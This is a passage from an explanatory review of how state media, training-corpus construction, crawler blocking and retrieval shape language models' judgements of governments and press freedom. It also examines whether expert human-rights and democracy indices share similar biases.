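Local-language answers differed from English ones mainly in closed countries, which seems to favour the state-media account, but this pattern depends on using English answers as the baseline. If English text is too harsh on every government, as it might be if much of it comes from a critical free press, local-language answers would look more favourable than they should in every country. A fairer baseline would shrink the gap in closed countries and make answers in the freest countries' languages look clearly too negative. Shifting the baseline equally for all countries would not remove the overall relationship with press freedom, but it could change whether the answers for closed countries or free ones look distorted.

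Comparing the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet when the baseline was Chinese. This makes it less likely that a peculiarity of English text produced the pattern. But Spanish and Chinese text have their own biases, so neither is a neutral baseline.

The researchers also asked the models about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If models simply wrote more positively in some languages, their answers about these two countries should have shown the same relationship with press freedom. In general they did not, though the models were somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of less free countries than in English.

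### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, according to Good Authority, and by the time it came out, companies had effectively retired the models it covered. So the team repeated several of the tests on newer models and published the results on a companion website.

The website's *Cross-National Audit* includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several DeepSeek and Grok models. Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports that the newer models' local-language answers tend to favour a government more, compared with their English answers, when the country's press is less free. The correlation is −0.89, so press freedom accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries in this difference. The comparison covers 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China, whose result comes from a different set of questions.

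A correlation this strong means that countries fall close to a straight line when plotted, but the gap between languages could still be small. The correlation also doesn't establish the cause, because countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in wealth, how much their people write online and how foreigners write about them.

The team switched to a panel of six models to judge most of the answers, which reduces the risk that one judge's preferences produced the result. It also left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. The original paper kept refusals, which usually counted as less favourable than a real answer, so a model that refused more often in one language could have a gap for that reason alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. Leaving refusals out makes the remaining comparisons cleaner,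 but it also ignores models' tendency to avoid criticising leaders, which may come from post-training.

A comparison between languages can miss favourable treatment that appears in both. In the website's *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were more favourable to China than its English ones only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In one English answer, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase.

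The *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models' answers in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, and its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times those of the average model. The test compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far any of them is from an accurate judgement.

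Newer models also completed many more of the official phrases than older ones did. Larger models generally memorize more, but the test had also changed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers, but kept the older models' original answers. It also began counting a match anywhere in an answer instead of only at the start, for both old and new models. Some of the increase may therefore come from the new instructions. Comparing official and general phrases within each model is more reliable, and the newer models again completed official phrases at least as often as general ones.

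### Patriotism and hostile coverage abroad

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media fits all six results best. The most obvious alternative is that people write more kindly about their own country than foreigners do, whether or not a government tells them to. The training experiment partly supports this, because training Llama 2 on even general Chinese web pages made it more favourable to China.

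But ordinary patriotism should affect free countries too. People in Denmark and Finland presumably write warmly about home, yet the models' answers in Danish and Finnish were no more favourable overall than their answers in English. Patriotism could explain the pattern only if it were much stronger in writing from countries with less press freedom. That could be true, but state control of the media may be the reason.

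Hostile foreign coverage is harder to rule out. Much English-language news comes from democracies, and Liu, Makarin and colleagues' findings on how countries portray one another suggest that this news may be especially harsh on closed governments. Models' answers about those governments would then be more favourable in the governments' own languages even if state media had no influence. The check with a Chinese baseline counts against this explanation, because Chinese newspapers have less reason to attack other closed governments. But the check used only 30% of the questions, and the pattern did not hold for every model.

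Childhood vaccination schedules provide a further check, because patriotism and hostility should have little effect on when children get vaccines. The researchers asked three GPT and Claude models about schedules in the languages of more than 59 countries. Among countries whose schedule differs from the American one, the models gave the correct local schedule more often if most of the language's speakers lived in that country. This fits the idea that a country's institutions can shape a model's answers through text in the country's language. But the most common answer across all languages was the American schedule, so text from a large country can outweigh what a smaller one publishes about itself.

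## Whether widely shared news is what models are trained on

Waight and colleagues found official Chinese wording in a training corpus, but the link between popular news and training data is much less direct. A crawler finds a single page on the newspaper's website no matter how many people share the article. Nearly all the posts behind Watson and colleagues' sharing ratio of 1.91 were on Facebook, which blocks most crawlers.

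Popularity could still affect training data in other ways. Developers can use votes to choose pages, links can steer crawlers towards well-known sites, other sites can copy or rewrite a story, and readers can add comments. Any effect depends on how developers filter the web.

### From web crawl to corpus

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit has been collecting since 2008. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open Olmo 3 models, describes each step from archive to corpus. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, the last from December 2024. They removed spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies reduced the total to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as the same article under different site headers, left 9.7 billion.

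The team then scored each document for quality and sorted the collection into 24 topics, including politics. To decide how much of each topic to use, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would do best on tests of subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. The final mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl. Academic papers, code and mathematics account for nearly all the rest, and Wikipedia makes up 0.04%.

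So the amount of political text in the mix depends partly on whether such text helps a model answer exam questions. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to find the best mixture for a widely used test of general knowledge. That mixture had far more science and technology than the web naturally contains, followed by history and health. Neither procedure accounts for how many people read or shared a page.

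### How popularity could still count

OpenAI used votes directly when it built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2. It collected pages that Reddit users had linked to if the post had a score of at least three from other users' votes. This low threshold filtered out junk but gave popular pages no extra weight, since a page with 30,000 points went in once, as did a page with three. It is hard to use OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, to check which outlets the rule favoured. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which compares ten corpora, reports that OpenWebText does not record the address or date of its pages.

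Reddit still has a faint influence on newer corpora. The program that scored pages for *Olmo 3* was trained partly on ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers that explain things simply, and partly on conversations with chatbots. It therefore gives higher scores to pages that resemble clear explanations, regardless of what readers thought of them. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training corpora, found that explanatory and news articles about science and health were the most likely to count as high quality, so a report on an arrested journalist may have less of an advantage.

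Common Crawl fetches more pages from sites that many other sites link to, so a newspaper whose stories blogs often link to could have more of its pages in the archive. But this priority applies to the whole site, including the newspaper's recipes and match reports. The crawler favours prominent outlets over obscure ones, which could affect how well a corpus covers different countries, but it doesn't favour bad news within an outlet.

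Copies are a more promising route, because developers handle them differently. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the K2 family, used the number of copies found as a rough sign of a document's quality. It repeated a document three times if it had two to five copies, five times for up to 100, eight times for up to 1,000 and ten times beyond that. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a widely used open corpus, removed copies within each crawl but not between crawls.

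Suppose 60 newspapers print the same news-agency report.

| Corpus | Treatment of copies | How often the report appears |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | One version kept across all crawls | Once, unless its quality score earns it repeats |
| K2-V2 | Repeats based on the number of copies | Five times |
| FineWeb | Copies removed within each crawl | Once for each crawl that includes it |

Even in K2-V2, going from 60 copies to 6,000 only doubles a document's weight. Documents with more than one copy supplied about 65% of the English web text in its mix, but those with over 100 copies made up only about 0.3% of the whole mix. Copies can also come from a crawler returning to the same page, so a high count may mean only that the page has been online for years. Where the copies are reprints, editors rather than readers chose to run them.

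Rewriting probably matters more than copying. If 60 newsrooms each write their own account of a minister's resignation, removing copies will leave most of those accounts in place. Gottesman and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of repetition helps a model learn a connection. A big story therefore has more influence on a model when many journalists write about it, and clicks could contribute if they influence what editors commission.

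Readers' reactions enter a corpus as text only through comment threads. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 formats, one of which was comment sections and forums, so some of this text remains after basic cleaning. *Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier corpus from the Olmo developers with a separate Reddit portion. The developers list no such source in their newer pre-training mix, though Common Crawl may contain some Reddit pages.

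Stricter filters seem to remove more of this conversation. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb that keeps only pages a classifier rated as educational. *The FineWeb Datasets* compares models trained on each by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. On Reddit posts, perplexity was 23.8 for the FineWeb model and 29.9 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On academic papers, the FineWeb-Edu model had the lower perplexity, 10.2 compared with 12.2. A filter like this reduces how much a model learns from angry comment threads, though it may also reduce how much it learns from ordinary news.

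### How much of the text is news

News is a substantial part of most web corpora. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that news sites such as the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera were well represented in C4, an older corpus. *Data, Data Everywhere* found that news articles, blogs and the homepages of people and organisations together made up over 65% of documents in the web crawls it examined. Most of the documents on sensitive subjects, such as war and protests, were news articles. News may therefore affect what a model learns about repression more than its share of the corpus suggests.

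The share of training data that counts as news depends on the definition. Wettig and colleagues count only journalists' reports on current events and put editorials, long features, interviews and press releases in other categories, so much of the commentary that criticises governments would not count as news. The share of documents that are news can also differ considerably from the share of tokens, because some kinds of page are much longer than others.

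### Publishers that turn crawlers away

The supply of news has changed since 2023, when OpenAI announced that website owners could block its training crawler, GPTBot, by naming it in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Following the file is voluntary, but studies in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed it.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked these files on the million most visited websites. GPTBot was blocked by 10.6% of them and by about a quarter of the top thousand. They also checked 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy and political leaning. Overall, 34.2% of these outlets blocked GPTBot, but the rate varied widely.

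| Rating of the outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Outlets with high ratings for accuracy supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in a crawl from 2020 and 0.26% in one from 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the fall, though the timing is consistent with that explanation. The share from strongly partisan websites rose over the same years, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how much. One comparison shows 27.7% of tokens rising to 31.0%, while the discussion section reports increases of about 50% for both left-wing and right-wing sites.

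These numbers may not describe the data behind the best-known chatbots. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers and block all others, because they have licensing agreements with OpenAI. So ChatGPT may learn from outlets that are disappearing from open corpora. Google offers publishers a separate setting. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) describes it as controlling whether Google may use their pages to train Gemini and to support its answers.

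Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove pages it has already saved. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl is no longer allowed to collect. A developer who combines many years of crawls, as the Olmo team did, still has the older articles, so the losses are greatest for recent events.

### State and public media in the FineWeb corpora

Li, Haider and colleagues' *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) is the largest audit of government-linked news in training data. It introduces a dataset called WorldStateMedia. The researchers took the web addresses of outlets listed in State Media Monitor and matched them against the English-language FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. State Media Monitor rates government-funded and government-influenced outlets by ownership, funding and editorial control. The matching produced 118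 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

"State media" here covers editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets such as Russia's RT. Li and colleagues reduced the database's seven ratings to two, "independent" and "controlled". In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of all state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

State media as a whole made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017, so that rise doesn't amount to a large volume of propaganda. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of pages from each kind of outlet.

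| Crawl | Independent, per 100,000 English pages | Controlled, per 100,000 English pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 220 | 140 |
| Early 2017 | 200 | 390 |
| Mid-2025 | 10 | 180 |

Controlled outlets' share of English pages is now less than half what it was in early 2017. Their share of state media rose to 93% because pages from independent outlets almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling, since the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less. Controlled outlets' share of state media rose from about 70% in late 2023 to 81% in early 2024, then from 85% to 93% in the first half of 2025.

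The controlled share had also jumped in the autumn of 2016, from 36% to 60% between one crawl and the next, but that was because the number of controlled pages more than doubled. Governments probably didn't double their output in a few weeks, so Common Crawl may have started to visit more of their sites.

Li and colleagues also applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. A Voice of America article from 2014 therefore counts as controlled, although the database still rated the agency as independent in 2024. The paper gives no reason for the reclassification. With the database's 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on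 the 2025 ratings.

The reclassification matters more for the collection as a whole. The US agency accounts for about 9.2 million of the 79 million English pages, more than all of Russia's state media (8.3 million). Adding up the figures for each country gives independent outlets about 41% of the English pages from all years combined, or about 53% if the US agency still counted as independent. For a model trained on the full FineWeb corpus, either figure describes the training data better than the roughly 7% left over for independent outlets in the latest crawl.

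Many of the 79 million pages are also the same articles collected repeatedly. They come from only 21 million web addresses, so each address appears nearly four times on average. FineWeb's developers kept such repeats because models trained without them performed worse. An article therefore appears more often in the training data if it stays online at an address that crawlers keep visiting, whether or not anyone shares it.

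State media are far more prominent in some smaller languages:

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of those state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

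The Uyghur figure may not reflect Chinese propaganda, because Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur, now also counts as controlled. The Chinese figure probably understates government influence, because the audit counts only pages on the outlets' own sites. Waight and colleagues' match rate of 1.64%, from a different corpus, covers official wording on any site.

### What happens to critical reporting

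Losing independent outlets could shift a model's picture of countries in either direction. The BBC and Canada's public broadcaster criticise their own governments, so without them the training data has less of the critical coverage that Loaiza and colleagues think makes models underrate free countries. If that coverage were the main reason, models trained mostly on recent crawls should underrate those countries less.

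But the same broadcasters report on governments that jail their own journalists. Critical coverage of a closed country comes much more from foreign reporters and exiles than it does for a free country, which has many other critics at home, including partisan websites that seldom block crawlers. If independent broadcasters are missing from the corpus, closed countries could lose a larger share of the criticism about them and look better by comparison. This would produce the pattern that Loaiza and colleagues describe, but because of publishers' decisions about crawlers rather than readers' taste for bad news.

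The "controlled" label doesn't show which effect is larger. Voice of America and Radio Free Asia publish much critical reporting on closed governments, and Qatar's Al Jazeera, also labelled controlled, covers abuses in many countries. The audit also leaves out private newspapers, which do most of the reporting in countries such as the United States. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a share of all news would be more informative than a share of all web pages, but they did not calculate one.

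None of these audits measured how positive or negative the text about each country was. To do that, researchers would need to find the passages about each government in a corpus and score their tone. Counting outlets and pages isn't enough, because one outlet may praise its own government and attack another.

A smaller analysis in the same paper shows how lopsided the supply can be. The researchers extracted factual statements from 215,984 English articles in Russian controlled media and 4,066 in Ukrainian controlled media. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the English statements on most topics related to Crimea. Russian articles described the peninsula as having "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones described an annexation. Coverage in the Russian and Ukrainian languages was much more balanced. Private news about Crimea would offset some of the imbalance in English, but the analysis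 doesn't include its volume.

### News that a chatbot looks up

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so news can influence their answers without being in their training data. The software finds pages that seem relevant and adds their text to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. One article can have a large effect on one answer. If heavily shared stories rank higher in search results, popularity may matter more in retrieval than in training.

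Li and colleagues tested how state media affect such answers, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asked which country a territory belongs to, in English or in a language of one of the claimants. They put the questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1. In some versions of the test, the models received articles only from the country whose language the question was in, and in others they received articles from all the claimants. The articles came either from English-language state media, aimed mostly at foreign readers, or from media in local languages.

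The researchers scored the answers against Wikipedia's account of who holds each territory. Their measure of bias compares answers in the language of the country in control with answers in the rival claimants' languages:

bias = (controller's agreement with Wikipedia − rivals' agreement) ÷ rivals' agreement

A bias of 100% would mean that answers in the controlling country's language agreed with Wikipedia twice as often as answers in rival languages, for example 80% of the time rather than 40%. When the models were given only one country's English-language articles, the bias exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R. Local-language articles had a weaker effect. The English articles may have been more slanted, or claims in English may have influenced the models' answers more.

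Articles from all sides made the models' answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate. Retrieving state media reduced the English answers' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and increased it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia pages increased it in 7 of 8. The Wikipedia result is somewhat circular because Wikipedia also supplied the answer key. The state media test gave the models no other sources, and all four models date from 2024.

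Newer chatbots with access to the whole web did better in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the US broadcaster NPR. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions in English about each story. One was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

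The chatbots rejected the false story in about three-quarters of their answers. NPR counted an answer as a rejection only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It did not count an answer in which Meta AI repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers in France and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. The chatbots left false claims wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than the ordinary links.

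Earlier NewsGuard tests had worse results. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* says that ten chatbots repeated Russian-linked falsehoods in a third of their responses in one audit. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web search had made chatbots more likely to spread false claims during breaking news, partly because they no longer declined to answer. The tests used different claims and scoring, so the figures don't measure how much chatbots have improved.

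Chatbots' success also depends on the sources they can find. The AI answers in NPR's test cited state-run and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Such sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, so the chatbots may have had better sources than they would for an obscure claim.

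Rejecting a false report is also easier than judging a government fairly. A good source can settle whether Ukraine bombed a monastery, but judging whether a country awards broadcasting licences fairly requires weighing many reports. A chatbot could therefore answer all of NPR's questions correctly and still rate that country's press too harshly or too kindly.

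## Whether expert ratings have the same distortion

Loaiza and colleagues measured a language model's error as its distance from an expert index, so any distortion in the index affects the measured error. The experts also read news and human rights reports. Since the 1980s, political scientists have argued over whether such ratings reflect how governments behave or how closely people watch them. They have mostly argued about whether governments abuse people less than they used to and whether democracy is declining around the world.

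### More monitoring, more recorded abuse

An information effect is a change in recorded abuse that comes from better information rather than worse treatment. Clark and Sikkink (2013), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, found such effects in two widely used datasets and in the annual reports both rely on, which come from Amnesty International and the US State Department. The first dataset, the Political Terror Scale, gives each country a score from 1 to 5. The second, CIRI, scores torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment separately from 0 (frequent) to 2 (none). Clark and Sikkink compared Latin American scores with data from truth commissions, which investigate past abuses, and advised extra caution in using the scores to judge whether human rights have changed.

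Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, illustrates the problem with three State Department reports on Guatemala.

| Year of the report | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on torture | 329 | 562 | 3,669 |
| Words in the whole report | 3,930 | 5,768 | 32,064 |
| CIRI torture score | 0 (frequent) | 1 (some) | 0 (frequent) |

Torture looks as common in 2001 as in 1981, but the 2001 score is based on 11 times as much text about torture. The extra text doesn't prove that torture had declined, since there may have been more torture to describe.

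Fariss argues that monitors now look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. State agents in Guatemala often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty, which then focused on political prisoners, did not document this until 1976. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment could in future count as torture. Fariss calls the expectations that monitors apply to governments the "standard of accountability".

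### A statistical model with a moving standard

Average scores from the annual reports barely changed between 1976 and 2010. To find out whether a rising standard was hiding an improvement, Fariss combined eight scores based on the reports with five records of mass killings and political executions. Monitors don't revise old reports, but researchers update the records of killings when new evidence appears. Fariss therefore assumed that the standard for recording killings stayed fixed. He let the standard change from year to year for most of the report-based scores, and in principle for all of them.

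A simplified version treats all countries as alike and uses one indicator of each type:

chance of the worst score = F(threshold − respect for rights), where F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

F turns any number into a probability. A higher threshold means a stricter standard, because it makes a country more likely to get the worst score for the same behaviour. Suppose the proportion of countries with mass killings falls from 12% to 5% between two years, while the proportion scored as having frequent torture stays at 40%.

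1. The threshold for mass killings is fixed at −2. If respect starts at 0, the chance of a mass killing is F(−2), or 12%. For this to fall to 5%, respect must have risen to 1, because F(−3) is 5%.
2. The threshold for torture starts at −0.4, because F(−0.4) is 40%.
3. If that threshold had stayed the same, only F(−1.4), or 20%, of countries would have had the worst torture score in the second year. The figure was still 40%, so the threshold must have risen to 0.6.

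A country that treated prisoners as before would now have a 65% chance of the worst torture score, up from 40%. If both thresholds were held fixed, the statistical model's estimate would be a compromise between one indicator that improved and one that did not.

With the real data, Fariss found that respect for rights worsened until the late 1970s and then improved. The version with a moving standard also fitted much better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. The thresholds for political imprisonment did not shift, which makes sense because Amnesty had monitored it from the start. But the better fit shows only that the report-based scores and the records of killings diverged, which could also have happened if governments had killed fewer people and tortured more.

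### What the improvement rests on

David Cingranelli, a co-creator of CIRI, and Mikhail Filippov tested how much the lesser abuses contributed to this result in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They replaced every score for abuses such as torture and imprisonment with random numbers and got the same improving trend. When they gave all the indicators similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

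The simplified example shows why random numbers made so little difference. If we replace the torture scores with random numbers, mass killings still fall from 12% to 5%, so respect still rises from 0 to 1, and the torture threshold moves to fit the new scores. In their online appendix, Cingranelli and Filippov extended the series to 2050, again with random numbers for the lesser abuses. Rights improved strongly if mass killings followed their pattern from 2001 to 2010, and not at all if they followed their 1980s pattern.

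In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) replied that the critics had misunderstood the standard of accountability, which concerns how monitors write their reports, not how academics later score them. Fariss also reported new simulations that supported the claim that practices are improving.

The random-number test shows that the conclusion depends on mass killings and lesser abuses rising and falling together, but it doesn't show that monitors' standards stayed the same. A government that stopped massacring villagers but tortured more prisoners could appear to improve. This dependence would be a bigger problem for press freedom, because most of the pressure on journalists that experts rate, such as interference by owners and officials, is very different from mass killing.

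The thresholds in Fariss's statistical model vary by year but not by country, so a stricter standard applies to every country. Even if Fariss is right, his argument doesn't show that experts rate open countries too harshly compared with closed ones. He says the reports remain useful for comparing governments in the same year, the kind of comparison Loaiza and colleagues made.

### Is democracy in decline?

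Average democracy scores from V-Dem and from Freedom House, a US organisation that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, have fallen modestly since about 2010. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether the decline also appears in objective indicators, which are facts that qualified experts with the same information would agree on.

| Indicator | Trend |
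|---|---|
| How often ruling parties lose elections | Roughly flat since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Slightly down |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | No clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Up since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Down since about 2008 |

Little and Meng argue that ruling parties should be winning more often if leaders were dismantling democracy in many countries. They accept that democracy has declined in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, but think the evidence for a large global decline is weak.

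One of their explanations for the experts' gloomier scores is a bias that all experts share and that changes over time:

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

V-Dem usually has five to ten experts answer each question about a country, and adjusts for some being stricter than others. But the adjustment assumes that each expert's strictness stays the same over time. Little and Meng suggest that growing news coverage of threats to democracy may have made many experts stricter at once. In one database built from published reports, the number of anti-democratic events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. This rise is steeper than even the change in the experts' scores, so Little and Meng infer that coverage intensified, though they accept that some of the increase may be real.

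Leaders may instead have switched to subtler methods that only experts notice. Little and Meng reply that successful subtle methods should still help leaders win elections. They also mention that unpopular leaders might need to cheat more just to win as often as before, but they know of no evidence for this.

### V-Dem's reply

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, defended V-Dem's scores against what they call "bad-vibes bias". V-Dem's experts, most of them citizens or residents of the countries they rate, answer specific questions, such as how much election violence there was, rather than judging democracy as a whole. General pessimism would change a country's overall score much only if it affected most experts' answers to many questions.

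They looked for several signs of such pessimism:

- A shared gloom should lower scores almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries had a clear decline in V-Dem's electoral democracy index, 11 had a clear improvement and more than 100 had no significant change.
- It should also make countries' scores move together more. If anything, yearly changes have become less alike.
- Experts who had become more pessimistic might lower their earlier ratings when they updated their work. Fewer than 1.4% revised any, and the revisions were not consistently downward.

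They also question whether news coverage came first. The number of countries whose scores had fallen over ten years began to rise around 2000, well before the surge in academic articles about backsliding. Real events could have driven both the ratings and the coverage.

The uneven declines are good evidence against a bias that affects every country equally. The test of revisions is weaker evidence, because an expert could become stricter about this year's events without revising old answers. Knutsen and colleagues also concede that V-Dem's statistical adjustment would probably fail if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time.

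Scores for free expression, censorship and the repression of civil society were among those that fell most often, while scores for the conduct of elections fell least. V-Dem's researchers think leaders now favour methods that are hard to observe, which would explain this. But an expert's mood can also more easily influence answers to questions about such methods. Press freedom is part of this disputed area, and the objective evidence on it is mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer murdered.

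Knutsen and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise the objective indicators. In one of the election databases that Little and Meng used, two coders agreed on only 83% of cases on average. Little and Meng's combined index, which they did not intend for rating single countries, gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017. The index had data on China for only four of its 12 indicators, and China's score fell in 2018 because the country abolished term limits for its leader. Across all countries, 43% of the yearly entries lacked at least a quarter of the indicators. Data also tended to be missing where V-Dem's scores were falling, which makes a decline harder to find. That comparison uses V-Dem's own scores to measure decline, so it can't settle whether those scores are right.

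*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) takes a middle position. It uses observable facts to predict the scores of three expert indices. The predicted scores show a decline that starts later and is milder than some of the original indices suggest. Freedom House's scores follow the recent facts least closely. In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng note that everyone in the debate agrees that democracy is declining in at least some countries.

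Later work has not settled the dispute. Democratic Erosion's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes subjective measures as more open to bias and objective ones as prone to missing what is hard to measure. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* treats the disagreement as partly a philosophical one about what it means for a measurement to be objective.

### Attacks that reach the news

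Most of this debate is about trends, but comparing open and closed countries requires evidence on how reporting varies between places. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared international news reports with a military dataset that listed almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported.

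Anyone using only the news would therefore have concluded that phones encouraged violence. Weidmann's summary (2015) states that the apparent effect vanished in the military data, though the published abstract more cautiously attributes part of it to reporting. Phone coverage plays the same role here as press freedom does in Loaiza and colleagues' argument, because places look more violent when violence there is easier to report.

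Researchers rarely have a nearly complete military record, so Weidmann also proposed a test that doesn't need one. An attack that kills 20 people will probably make the news with or without phones, but a minor one may go unreported without them. If phones only affect reporting, the apparent link between phones and violence should weaken as attacks become deadlier. Weidmann found this pattern in data from an earlier study of Africa.

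### What a gap can mean

A language model's score and the experts' score can each be wrong, and subtracting one from the other gives only the difference between their errors:

model's score − experts' score = model's error − experts' error

The scores in this table are invented.

| True score | Experts' score | Model's score | Gap | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 60 | −15 | The language model |
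| 60 | 75 | 60 | −15 | The experts |
| 75 | 60 | 60 | 0 | Both |

An audit would find the same fault in the first two cases and none in the third, even though the language model is as wrong in the third as in the first. Shared errors are plausible because experts and language models both learn from news and human rights reports. A language model may also have been trained on the index itself, and could then repeat the experts' mistakes without having been trained on any of the original evidence.

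Expert error in the World Press Freedom Index (WPFI) could explain language models' lower ratings only if the experts were too generous, but information effects and shared pessimism would make them too harsh. If either affects the WPFI, language models underrate press freedom by more than Loaiza and colleagues' figures suggest. It is uncertain whether the WPFI has these biases, because neither Clark and Sikkink nor Little and Meng studied it.

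Old reports create a further problem for language models because a training corpus can include reports that monitors wrote to different standards, such as those on Guatemala from 1981 and 2001. Fariss warns that researchers need to check whether documents from different years are comparable before either people or software analyse them.

### Corrections that could carry over

Weidmann's test would be the easiest to adapt. If heavy coverage makes language models underrate open countries, the error should be largest for minor abuses, such as a minister's phone call to an editor, and smallest for murders of journalists, which are hard to miss anywhere. Because Reporters Without Borders (RSF) does not publish scores for individual questions, researchers would need another record of each type of abuse. Insurgents' deadliest attacks usually make the news, but a censor may try hardest to hide the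 worst abuses, so the test could also mislead in closed countries.

Researchers could also use fixed reference points, as Fariss did. They could compare countries that are similar on facts that depend little on the volume of news coverage, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election. If a language model gave lower ratings to the countries with more coverage, coverage would be a likely cause. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* suggests a more general version, in which researchers would predict the model's ratings from many such facts and check whether the remaining differences correlate with the amount of coverage. Both methods would have the weakness that Cingranelli and Filippov found, because the results would depend on which facts the researchers chose.

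An audit could apply V-Dem's adjustment for strict experts to language models by treating each model as another expert. This would correct for a model that is harsher than the rest, but not for an error that all of them share. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so agreement among the six that Loaiza and colleagues tested is weaker evidence than agreement among six people who had studied a country independently. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked new experts to rate selected dates as far back as 1900, which gives them a wider frame of reference for judging recent events. Asking a language model to rate several countries or periods together, instead of one at a time, may help an audit in a similar way.

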